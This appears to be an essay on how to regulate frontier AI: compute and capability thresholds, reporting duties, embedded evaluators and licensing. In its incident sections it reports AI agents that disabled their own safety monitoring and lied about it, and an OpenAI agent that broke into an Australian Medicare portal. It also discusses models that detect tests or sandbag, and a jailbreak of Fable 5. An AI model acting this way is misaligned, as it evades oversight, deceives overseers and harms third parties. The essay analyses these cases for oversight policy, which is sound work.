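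These projections may overstate what someone with a few chips could do. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) discusses improvements that help large training runs much more than small ones. In his invented example, a technique makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 FLOP and four times as efficient at 10^25. If improvements follow this pattern, the yearly efficiency gains measured on big models would be too high an estimate for a small hidden project.

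Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) points out that better hardware and continued investment could also bring more developers above a fixed threshold over time. The threshold can then become too strict for ordinary developers while the capabilities it was meant to catch fall below it. Lowering it to catch those capabilities adds to the burden on ordinary developers. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, complained about the growing reach of a draft federal bill with a threshold of 10^25, writing that it "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces his post.

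California requires its Department of Technology to review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and recommend whether to change them. The department must consider how early a developer can know that it is covered, how easily coverage can be determined, and whether outsiders can verify it. But the department can only advise the legislature, and at the sixfold annual rate, a year's delay would leave the existing threshold six times too high.

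### What Anthropic disclosed in December 2026

On 4 December 2026 Anthropic said that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, each took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (Radar Digital, 2026) attributes the statement to Kaplan. His colleague Sam McCandlish added that many used considerably less. McCandlish also clarified that the figure includes post-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong. Leaving out reinforcement learning therefore does not explain the low figure.

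Kaplan went further, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), saying that a developer might stay at the frontier without any single run above 10^26, even if it did not limit its own pace. He still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies need huge amounts of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. Anthropic has argued since June for a threshold of 10^25, so the disclosure supports a position it already held.

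Under SB 53, a company is a frontier developer if it has even one model above the threshold, released or not. If its revenue also exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year, as Anthropic's easily did, it is a large frontier developer and has the heaviest duties. Anthropic would fall outside the law only if all of its models, not just most of them, were below the threshold, including unreleased models and any now in training.

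That seems unlikely, though no published number proves it either way. In the LessWrong discussion, Vladimir Nesov says he thinks the company's largest models, Mythos and Fable, probably used more than 10^26. Outsiders know little about these amounts, and Nesov has revised his own estimates. He had put some of the smaller Opus models at about 3 × 10^26, but now thinks several of them were probably below 10^26.

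SB 53 can cover a company without covering all its models. According to the National Law Review, a frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. A model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations is not a frontier model under this law. Anthropic could therefore train a model below that threshold that advanced the state of the art, and release it without having to publish that report. A rival that used equally efficient methods and never crossed the threshold would have no obligations under SB 53, however large its revenue.

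The disclosure also weakens one of Sacks's arguments. Four days earlier, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he had said that 10^25 FLOPs was about one-hundredth of the compute used for leading models. For most of Anthropic's 2026 models, the gap is less than tenfold. His concern about the cost to smaller developers still holds, since a threshold of 10^25 would cover companies with about $14 million to spend on a training run.

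### Testing what a model can do

A rule could instead cover any model that reaches a certain level of ability. It would still work as training methods improve, because it relies on measuring ability directly rather than estimating it from compute. The main drawback is that nobody can run the full test until the model exists, and by then thieves can steal its weights and the company can use it internally. A poor test may also miss an ability that a skilled user later finds.

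The US government has chosen this approach for hacking. In June 2026, President Trump issued Executive Order 14409, which told a group led by the National Security Agency (NSA) to set up a framework for early government access to new models (De Mooy, 2026, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*). A classified benchmark of cyber capabilities determines which models count as "covered frontier models". Participating developers are asked to give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to their first trusted partners.

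Secrecy keeps developers from training their models to do well or badly on the test questions. But it also means that developers cannot know in advance whether a model will qualify, and outsiders cannot check the decision. The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside validation.

This test would miss a model that was mediocre at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon. It would also miss any model whose developer declined to take part. A specialised tool that helps defenders find flaws in their own software might be covered even though it posed little danger. Adding tests for other threats would catch more of the dangerous models, but officials would have to keep each new test current.

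Rules based on broader measures don't need to list every threat. OpenAI proposes basing shared limits on pretraining loss, which developers can measure before reinforcement learning begins. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a comment that loss is a much better guide than compute alone, since much of the recent acceleration comes from efficiency. But loss can still rank models in the wrong order. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.876 and its o3 model had 0.902, where lower is better. But o3, which had much more reinforcement learning, scored 149 on Anthropic's version of a general capability index, while GPT-4.5 scored 137. A rule that covered every model with a loss below 0.89 would have applied to GPT-4.5 but not to the more capable o3.

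Loss also keeps falling, and the pace can change. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. A limit set 0.05 below the best model's loss would have taken more than two years to reach at the old rate, but would take less than four months at the new one.

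Kaplan would give more weight to general capability scores after training. According to 凤凰网, one of his reasons is that a company can make its pretraining loss look worse at almost no cost, because customers do not pay for loss. The company could get a lower capability score only by selling a worse product or lying about the results.

### Looking at the company instead of the model

Rules can also depend on the developer's size. SB 53 measures size by revenue, and a California Assembly analysis of the bill describes lighter duties for developers that meet only the compute test. Revenue is simple to check, and a revenue threshold protects small firms, but revenue is a poor measure of danger. A laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and no product would not count as large. Neither would a company in its first year of rapid sales, because the law uses revenue from the previous calendar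 year. A revenue test alone would also cover supermarkets and oil companies, so lawmakers have to combine it with another test.

Spending on AI research is a better sign of what a company is trying to do than the compute used to train any one model. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. That includes the cost of serving customers, but it shows why a spending test works better than a compute threshold, because spending grew this much even though most of the company's models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train.

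SB 27, a California bill introduced on 8 December 2026, combines the two approaches. According to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the bill's strictest rules would cover a developer that has spent more than $1 billion on frontier research and development in the past 12 months, including staff pay, and has trained at least one model above 10^25 FLOP. A company that copies the leaders cheaply through distillation could avoid these rules by staying below $1 billion. A large company with an expensive but unsuccessful AI programme would be covered even if its models threatened nobody.

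Spending tests also give companies a reason to relabel their work. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) tried to define which computing counts as improving AI, for use in limits on the pace of development. They note that the simplest robust definition would count everything an AI company does, but they prefer a narrower one that leaves room for safety research and serving customers. They accept that this definition should include some harmless work by mistake rather than miss work that speeds up progress. Regulators deciding which companies to cover face the same choice between broad and narrow definitions, and total spending is easier to audit.

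How a law combines its tests matters as much as the thresholds it sets. If a developer must meet both tests to be covered, it can avoid the rules by staying below either threshold. California's earlier bill, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, which the governor vetoed in 2024, had this weakness. It would have counted a fine-tuned version of a covered model as a new covered model only if the fine-tuning exceeded a compute threshold and cost more than $10 million. As chips become cheaper, developers can do more fine-tuning without exceeding $10 million. If meeting either test is enough, fewer dangerous developers escape the rules, but more harmless ones have to comply.

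California is now considering much wider coverage. Recommendations in the Governor's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) would have the state set baseline standards for all AI companies. No developer would be too small to be covered, but the rules would burden even a two-person start-up unless the baseline were very light. Reason Foundation defends narrow coverage in *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, but accepts that the law's value depends on the state keeping its definition of "frontier" up to date.

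A sensible compromise would put light duties on anyone above a low compute threshold and heavier ones on companies that spend a lot on frontier research. The regulator would also need a power like the Commission's to designate an unusually capable model that meets neither test. That power would be the only protection against a small developer that built such a model because it had a very good idea, and the regulator could use it only if it found out about the model.

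### Computing used after training

All these rules have trouble accounting for the computing power used to run a finished model. A model can often do better if it reasons for longer, or makes many attempts and keeps the best. If a model has a 5% chance of breaking into a system on each independent attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4%. Repeated attempts work especially well for hacking because the attacker can tell when one has succeeded.

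Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, found that the EU's act, the repealed US order of 2023 and the UK's emerging approach impose no duties based on the computing used to run a model. He suggests that a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in a single pass might need only 10^24 in one that samples repeatedly or reasons at length. If so, a developer could stay below both the EU's and California's training thresholds, and the rest of the computing would happen when people use the model.

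Adding users' computing to the training total would not solve this. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter per token, so Llama 3.1 needs about 8 × 10^11 FLOP for each token. A hundred attempts of a million tokens each would take about 8 × 10^19 FLOP, roughly 1/470,000 of what Meta used to train it. Adding that would not push a model over any of the thresholds, even if the extra attempts made the difference between failure and success.

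Capability tests can account for this only if the testers give the model as much time and as many attempts as a determined user would, and also guess what tools others will build around it. Ansari concludes that training thresholds are still useful for picking out models that deserve a closer look, but cannot govern what happens after training.

The gap is smaller where a dangerous result needs enormous running time. Barnett notes that such work may be possible only in large clusters, which a government might already be monitoring. Under SB 27, the AI agents a company runs in its own research would also count towards a cap on its research computing. Neither measure helps with a downloaded model that needs only a few chips and a hundred attempts to produce a dangerous result.

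## Finding out what happens inside AI companies

A regulator can see a developer's products and data centres from outside, but not how a model behaved in testing, what staff use it for before release, or whether someone has stolen its weights. To learn these things, the regulator depends on the company's own registration, safety reports and incident reports, and on employees, auditors and embedded evaluators, who can contradict the company.

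### What three legal texts require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) is already in force. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The EU's code of practice is voluntary, but developers who don't follow it must find another way to comply with the AI Act, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. The Commission has been able to enforce the Act since 2 August 2026.

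| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | None | Statement of owners and contacts, renewed every two years | Notice to the Commission, under the AI Act itself |
| Report on a new model | Public, due by release | Public, due by release | Confidential and much fuller, due by release |
| Internal use | Summary of risk assessments, normally every three months | The same, but the state must agree to any other schedule | Part of the report on the model |
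| Deadline for incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Whistleblowers | Protection for safety staff | No provisions | Non-retaliation listed as a sign of good practice |
| Outside evaluation | Company discloses how far it used any | The same | Required, with two exceptions |

In both states, most of these duties apply only to large frontier developers, which New York defines by the same revenue test as California.

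### Registration and safety reports

Through registration, a regulator learns which companies exist and whom to call. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which contains the final text of the RAISE Act, bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. A privately held company must list everyone who owns 5% or more of it. A new office in the Department of Financial Services collects the statements and charges developers the cost of administering the law. A company could lie about its owners, but officials can check its list against other corporate records. The statement is easy to prepare because it doesn't include any information about the models.

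Safety reports reveal more but are harder to check. In both states, a large developer must publish a framework that describes how it tests for dangerous capabilities, protects unreleased weights and decides whether to release a model or use it extensively in-house. With each new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments. Both laws define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also help with weapons of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade control.

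Neither law provides for anyone to repeat the company's tests. Both forbid materially false or misleading statements, except reasonable ones made in good faith. The easiest way for a company to mislead a state would be to test a model with little effort and report the low score accurately. California's Office of Emergency Services receives the summaries on internal use, but SB 53 gives it no power to demand the full assessments or examine the model. Developers can remove trade secrets from what they publish if they describe and justify the removal and keep the original for five years.

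The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) requires a developer to explain why the risks are acceptable and what would make them unacceptable. The developer must provide all relevant test results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each test, and the Commission's AI Office can ask for more. A reader of the samples might notice, for example, that a model failed a task because of a software bug. However, the company draws the samples itself, so a dishonest company could select them instead of drawing them at random.

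A report like this takes a lot of specialist work. The code suggests that most evaluations need at least 20 business days, a long delay for a company whose rivals are only a few months behind. The report is also valuable to spies and competitors because it must outline how the developer plans to improve the model over the next six months.

### Why internal deployment matters most

SB 53 and the RAISE Act define deployment as making a model available to a third party, so a company that keeps a model for its own use never has to publish the report on it. The EU report is due when the developer places the model on the market. If a company finished a model in January, used it to build a successor and released the first model in June, the regulator would get the main report on that model five months into work on the successor, which might be almost complete by then.

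Knowing what happens inside AI companies matters more because a model may contribute to serious harm without reaching the public. Barnett argues that a model too weak to cause a catastrophe may still speed up the research that produces a model that could. He would restrain these weaker models too, and he warns that the danger of automating AI research may be harder to notice than the danger of a model with an obviously harmful skill.

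AI companies already use their models for AI research and development. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26% of this work at the company in August, up from less than 1% in February. People supervised the work. The estimate is rough because it relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. But if it is approximately right, a regulator receiving a summary every three months would have received only about two during that change.

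California's summaries are also limited in content. They cover "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, but the developer decides how to carry out the assessment and what to include. It can also replace the quarterly schedule with another reasonable one by informing the state in writing. The EU code asks developers to run lighter tests throughout a model's life and to describe how they have used the model to build or oversee others. However, the AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so a company could argue that it has no obligations for a model it never sells.

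Better measures could make these reports more useful. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), Chan and colleagues propose that companies track several, including:

- **The capital share of research spending.** A company that spends $4 billion on computing for research and $1 billion on researchers has a capital share of 80%. A rising share may mean that AI is taking over researchers' work, but it could also mean that chips have become more expensive.
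- **How researchers spend their time.** If they stop writing code and mostly review what AI agents have written, automation has probably advanced.
- **Subversion incidents.** These are cases in which an AI system works against the people or controls that are meant to oversee it.

A company could manipulate any one of these figures, for example by classifying research computing as customer service. If a regulator could also inspect its payroll, cloud bills and computer logs, the company would have more trouble keeping a false set of figures consistent with them. Collecting the figures would be fairly cheap. The bigger drawback for the company is that publishing them would show rivals how quickly its research is speeding up.

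### Incident reports

In an incident report, a developer tells the regulator what went wrong, when, and whether it was using the model internally. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it. New York gives them 72 hours from when they know enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. In both states the limit is 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

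The EU's deadlines depend on the harm, according to the code's text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They start when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved:

| What the model's involvement led to | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days |
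| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

The developer must then send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

The definition of an incident matters more than the deadline. Under both American laws, unauthorised access to a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A foreign intelligence service could copy a company's best model, and the company would not have to file an incident report until someone was killed or injured. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the regulator would probably already know about it from news reports.

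Only one category does not require harm. It covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". In October 2026, OpenAI described two cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*. One of the agents then falsely denied it. It is debatable whether either case materially increased catastrophic risk, and OpenAI would be the first to decide. Officials can form their own view because OpenAI chose to publish these cases, but another company could decide that a similar case did not qualify and tell no one.

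Writing up an incident is a small burden compared with the embarrassment if it becomes public. Both states therefore exempt incident reports from their public-records laws and will publish only anonymised information about them each year. This should encourage companies to report, but it also prevents outsiders from noticing when a known incident is missing from the reports.

### The Medicare breach

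The best-documented test of incident reporting so far is a case in which none of these duties applied. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government released to parliament. Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of a public model was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one health agency, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI told the government that it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

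| Stage | Date | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| Agent breaches the portal | 19 June | 0 |
| OpenAI's security team has documented the incident | By 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI emails the agency that runs Medicare | 10 September | 83 |
| Agency staff see the email | 11 September | 84 |
| The prime minister's office learns of the breach | About 19 September | 92 |

OpenAI sent its warning to an address for tip-offs from the public, and nobody at the agency noticed it for almost 36 hours. The government therefore added to the delay, though by far less than the company did. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the breach and the response. The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026) reported that the company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, answered questions from Australian lawmakers on 6 October.

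On the published facts, SB 53 would not have required a report, even if the model was large enough to fall under the law. Nobody died or was injured, the damage was far below $1 billion, and there is no sign that the agent deceived OpenAI. The EU code's five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches would have been much more useful. Since OpenAI had documented the incident by 12 August, that deadline would have expired by 17 August, 24 days before the company sent its email. But the report would have gone to Brussels instead of Canberra, and OpenAI could have argued that the AI Act does not apply to its internal research.

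A deadline of this kind would not have shortened the first stage much, because it starts only when the company knows something. OpenAI found the breach through a retrospective review of what it called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". A company that never looks through its old records will find fewer incidents to report. A law could remove the advantage of not looking by requiring companies to keep records of what their agents do and search them regularly.

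The breach was one of many. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reported that by 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. The company deserves some credit, since few laws obliged it to publish anything. But most of the disclosures came months after the events, and the total is weak evidence of how OpenAI compares with its rivals, because a company with no published cases may have safer agents or may have searched less thoroughly.

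Incident reporting may become mandatory across the United States. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes the SAFE AI Act, a planned federal bill that would require it. To cover a case like the Medicare breach, the bill would have to require reports of unauthorised intrusions by a company's own agents, even if nobody was hurt.

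### Employees who report concerns

Employees can tell a regulator what the company has left out, such as a failed test or a warning that executives ignored. In June 2024, current and former OpenAI employees published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". The California Assembly quoted it in an analysis of SB 1047, including its claim that AI companies have "financial incentives to avoid effective oversight".

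SB 53 forbids frontier developers from punishing or silencing a "covered employee" who reports a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The protection covers reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager. If the employee shows that the report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who reports through it.

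SB 53 covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who trains models and happens to see an alarming result is probably not covered, and neither is an outside contractor. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report a violation. But SB 53 leaves so much to the company that something can be dangerous without violating any rule, and an engineer who reports such a danger has much weaker protection.

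New York's legislature dropped whistleblower protections and outside audits from the final RAISE Act, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The EU code lists non-retaliation only as an example of a healthy risk culture. Its drafters considered existing legal protection inadequate and asked the AI Office to set up a dedicated channel for anonymous reports.

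Protecting whistleblowers costs little, though the state does need investigators who can tell a serious warning from a mistake or a grudge. Whistleblowers may still lose their careers, even if the law is on their side. A dishonest company can also reduce its risk of exposure by letting fewer people see sensitive results. Automation may have the same effect unintentionally, because fewer people witness work done by AI agents.

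### Outside audits

An auditor checks whether a company follows the law or its own framework, while an outside evaluator tests the model. Both need access that only the company can give, so the rules about access and independence matter as much as the duty to hire them.

The American laws require very little. According to the California Assembly, an earlier draft of SB 53 would have required annual third-party audits from 2030, to give a young auditing industry time to grow. The final law only requires large developers to describe their approach to using third parties and to disclose how much third parties were involved in assessing each new model. A company could comply by disclosing that none were involved. The White House accord promises more but, as Stan notes, sets no deadline for the auditors to finish.

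The EU code requires qualified outside evaluators who are independent of the developer, financially and otherwise. They should get enough time and computing power, and access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. Access to that version matters because a criminal may get around the safeguards, and a test of the protected version would not show what the model could then do.

A developer can skip outside evaluation if the model is no riskier than one that has already passed a full assessment, or if it searches early and finds nobody qualified, for example after a public call that stays open for 20 business days. The second exception is reasonable while evaluators are scarce, but it gives a reluctant company an incentive to search badly. The code tries to limit this by requiring the company to allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.

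A dishonest company could also let the evaluator test one model and then use another. The evaluator can detect this by recording a digital fingerprint of the weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters them, and later checking it against the model in use, but only if the company allows the later check. Every audit also exposes sensitive material to more people, who could leak it or become targets for thieves.

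### Evaluators who work inside the company

An evaluator embedded in the company can attend meetings, read internal messages and notice when a new model starts doing research, while an auditor who visits once a year sees what the company has prepared. Two leading developers have recently let outside assessors in.

In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given employee-like access to six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

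| | METR at Anthropic | Four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each assessor |
| Removing text from reports | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| Stopping or delaying reports | Anthropic has no veto | Assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can request delays |
| Ending access | No law requires Anthropic to continue | No law requires OpenAI to continue |

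METR's position at Anthropic looks stronger because its general access lets it follow leads that nobody anticipated when drafting the agreement. The advantage of OpenAI's arrangement is that four organisations with different methods are less likely to all overlook the same problem. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access than METR and more limited rights to publish.

The provision on redaction may turn out to be the most important. If a new training method has made a model much more capable, that worrying fact is also a trade secret, and redacting it could leave little of substance in the report. One remedy would be to send the full report to a regulator in confidence and publish a redacted version.

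A company's ability to end an assessor's access is a less visible form of influence. An assessor that expects to lose access after a harsh report has a reason to write a milder one, even if nobody threatens it. A statute could remove that pressure. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), the draft SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, so the evaluators' presence would not depend on a company's goodwill.

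The direct cost of assessors is small. Even if six assessors cost $1 million each per year, the total would be less than 0.1% of the nearly $10 billion that Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in one quarter of 2026. The bigger drawback is the security risk, since every assessor with an employee's access is another person a spy could recruit. A company determined to hide a project could also still run it on separate systems and discuss it in meetings without inviting the assessors.

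### Inspectors at nuclear plants and examiners in banks

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed resident inspectors at nuclear power plants since the late 1970s. Federal rules give them "immediate unfettered access", equivalent to that of regular plant employees. Plant staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector is coming, and the operator must provide a free office. The main difference from the arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI is that the operator cannot send the inspectors away and keep its licence.

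Even these powers did not prevent a near-disaster at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In March 2002, workers found that leaking boric acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid. Only an inner lining of stainless steel, about a centimetre thick, still held back the high-pressure coolant. In a 2004 report, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that NRC inspectors had known about signs of leakage and corrosion but had not recognised their importance or fully passed the information on. The NRC also considered the owner a good performer, so it had inspected the plant less and asked fewer questions. The operator later acknowledged that prosecutors could prove its employees had knowingly misled the NRC about the plant's safety.

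Anthropic compares METR's staff to resident bank examiners, who work full-time inside the largest American banks. JPMorgan Chase had about 65 of them in 2012, when its London traders lost more than $6 billion on complex credit bets. A Senate subcommittee reported in 2013 that the bank had left the trading portfolio out of routine reports to the examiners and had not told them when the portfolio grew tenfold in 2011. Examiners can also see a problem and fail to get it fixed. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings, about three times the average for similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's own review.

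Resident inspectors may still be useful despite these failures, because the problems they catch early rarely become famous. But the failures suggest that AI evaluators would have a harder job. Metallurgists already understood how boric acid corrodes steel, and the inspectors still missed what it meant. Nobody has comparable knowledge of which signs in a new AI model come before a disaster. A reactor also stays in one place, but an AI company can copy a model to another data centre in minutes.

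### When the tests are wrong

All these channels pass on measurements that may be wrong. A model may get too little time or poor tools during a test, or it may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Under the EU code, developers should minimise both problems, including "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately performs below its ability.

The second problem has been growing for some time. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. That model is now well behind the most capable models, and there is little reason to expect newer ones to be worse at telling the two apart.

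Tests can miss misbehaviour if a model recognises that it is being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of real tasks. If it behaves the same way in tests, the chance that 1,000 independent tests reveal no misbehaviour is 0.99^1000, or about 0.004%. If it instead recognises 90% of tests and always behaves well in those, it misbehaves in only 0.1% of all tests, and that chance rises to 0.999^1000, or about 37%. The company could then report a clean result honestly, and an auditor who repeated the tests might well get the same one.

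Evaluators can make tests more realistic, read the reasoning that a model writes down, or study records of real work. Records have the advantage of showing the model doing actual tasks, and OpenAI uncovered the Medicare breach by reviewing past runs. But they show only what a model has already done, and a new model has no record. If everyone involved mistakenly believes a new model is safe, a duty to disclose would not reveal the mistake, because nobody is hiding anything.

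## Approvals, stop orders and penalties

A regulator needs legal power to act on what it knows. It can make developers wait for permission, or let them go ahead and stop them if a model turns out to be dangerous. Either system needs penalties for developers who disobey. In the summer of 2026, the US government used something close to both systems with Anthropic and OpenAI, although Congress had passed no law for either.

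### How licensing would work

Licensing once had support within the industry. OpenAI openly called for it in 2023, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* recalls. The bills now before Congress, and American practice with drugs and nuclear reactors, suggest a procedure with five steps:

1. The developer applies before doing something that the law restricts, which could be training a model, using it internally or releasing it. The application describes the model, the developer's own test results, the safeguards and the protection of the weights.
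2. The regulator tests the model, or an outside body does so on its behalf.
3. The regulator decides whether the model meets the legal standard.
4. If it approves the model, it attaches conditions. The developer might have to vet customers who want hacking tools, watch for misuse and apply again before making a major change.
5. A developer that disagrees can appeal to a court. Judges normally check whether the regulator obeyed the law and had reasonable grounds, but do not repeat the tests.

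The most important choice is which activity requires a licence. If only release requires one, the regulator has no control over a company that keeps a model for its own research. Requiring a licence for training would give the regulator that control, but it would have to decide before anyone could test the model, relying on the developer's plans and on results from smaller models.

The law also has to settle what happens if the regulator misses its deadline. An understaffed agency will let models through unexamined if silence counts as approval, and will hold up the whole industry if silence counts as refusal. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) makes a similar point about one proposed testing requirement, which would have force only in proportion to the capacity of CAISI, the government's testing centre. Suppose five developers each submit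 six models a year and each test takes one team 30 days. The work comes to 900 team-days, so the agency needs at least three teams, even if they work every day of the year.

Developers' frequent model updates complicate the fourth step. Requiring a new licence for every change would give the regulator more applications than it could handle, but ignoring small changes would let a developer make a large change in many small parts.

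Licensing makes it much easier to prove that a company broke the law. The regulator needs to show only that the company released the model without a licence, not that the model was dangerous.

### Who has to prove what

Licensing requires the developer to show that its model is safe enough, whereas a stop order usually requires the government to show that the model is dangerous. When the evidence is unclear, a developer would therefore be refused a license but could usually avoid a stop order.

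Suppose that, after all available tests, a regulator estimates a 20% probability that a model could cause a catastrophe. If the law requires the developer to show that this probability is below 5%, the regulator refuses the licence. If the law instead requires the government to show that the model is more likely than not to be dangerous, the model stays in use. The two laws give opposite results for every model with an estimated probability between 5% and 50%, and with today's tests many models could fall in that range.

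Opponents of licensing can reply that nobody can prove a new model lacks a dangerous ability, so a strict standard amounts to a ban, while a lenient one approves any model that passes the known tests. This is a real difficulty, but leaving the burden of proof on the government does not remove the uncertainty, and the public bears the risk while the government gathers evidence.

The burden also affects whether a model can be used during an appeal. A model without a licence stays off the market until the developer wins, but a company that receives a stop order can ask a judge to suspend the order, and the model may return to use while the case continues.

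Some stop orders need a judge from the start. Under an earlier version of the FRONTIER Act, a House bill, a private verifier could find a product too dangerous to release, and a state or federal attorney general could then ask a court to block it, according to Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*. Requiring a court order protects companies from hasty officials, but the government must then persuade a judge with no technical training, perhaps within days. Alternatively, an agency could issue the order itself, and the company would have to sue to overturn it.

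### How Washington took two models offline

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework for early government access to new models. The order said that nothing in the section on this framework authorised a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that the early access period might be too short to identify a model's risks.

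Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic had launched days before. The order applied both inside the United States and abroad, and it covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no practical way to sort its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone (Wheatley, 2026, *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models*). The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the order as the first known use of US export controls of this kind.

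The two sides disagreed about why it happened. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, said the White House had asked Dario Amodei to fix Fable 5 or withdraw it, and that Amodei had declined. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had told senior officials that his researchers used the model to get information that could help with cyberattacks. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors, so it had little commercial reason to invent a problem.

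Anthropic called the order a "misunderstanding". It said officials had given it only verbal evidence of a possible jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards), and that the jailbreak was narrow. According to Greenberg Traurig, the company also said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position.

On 9 June Xander Davies of the UK's AISI wrote that his team had needed only a few hours to get past Fable 5's safeguards and have it answer malicious questions. After two more days, the team could sometimes get it to carry out several steps of an attack. Davies called this substantial progress towards a universal jailbreak, which would work for almost any request, but did not claim that the team had completed one. This independent evidence makes the government's concern look reasonable, but it does not show that the concern justified a worldwide shutdown. According to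 Wheatley, it was unclear whether the British work had prompted the order.

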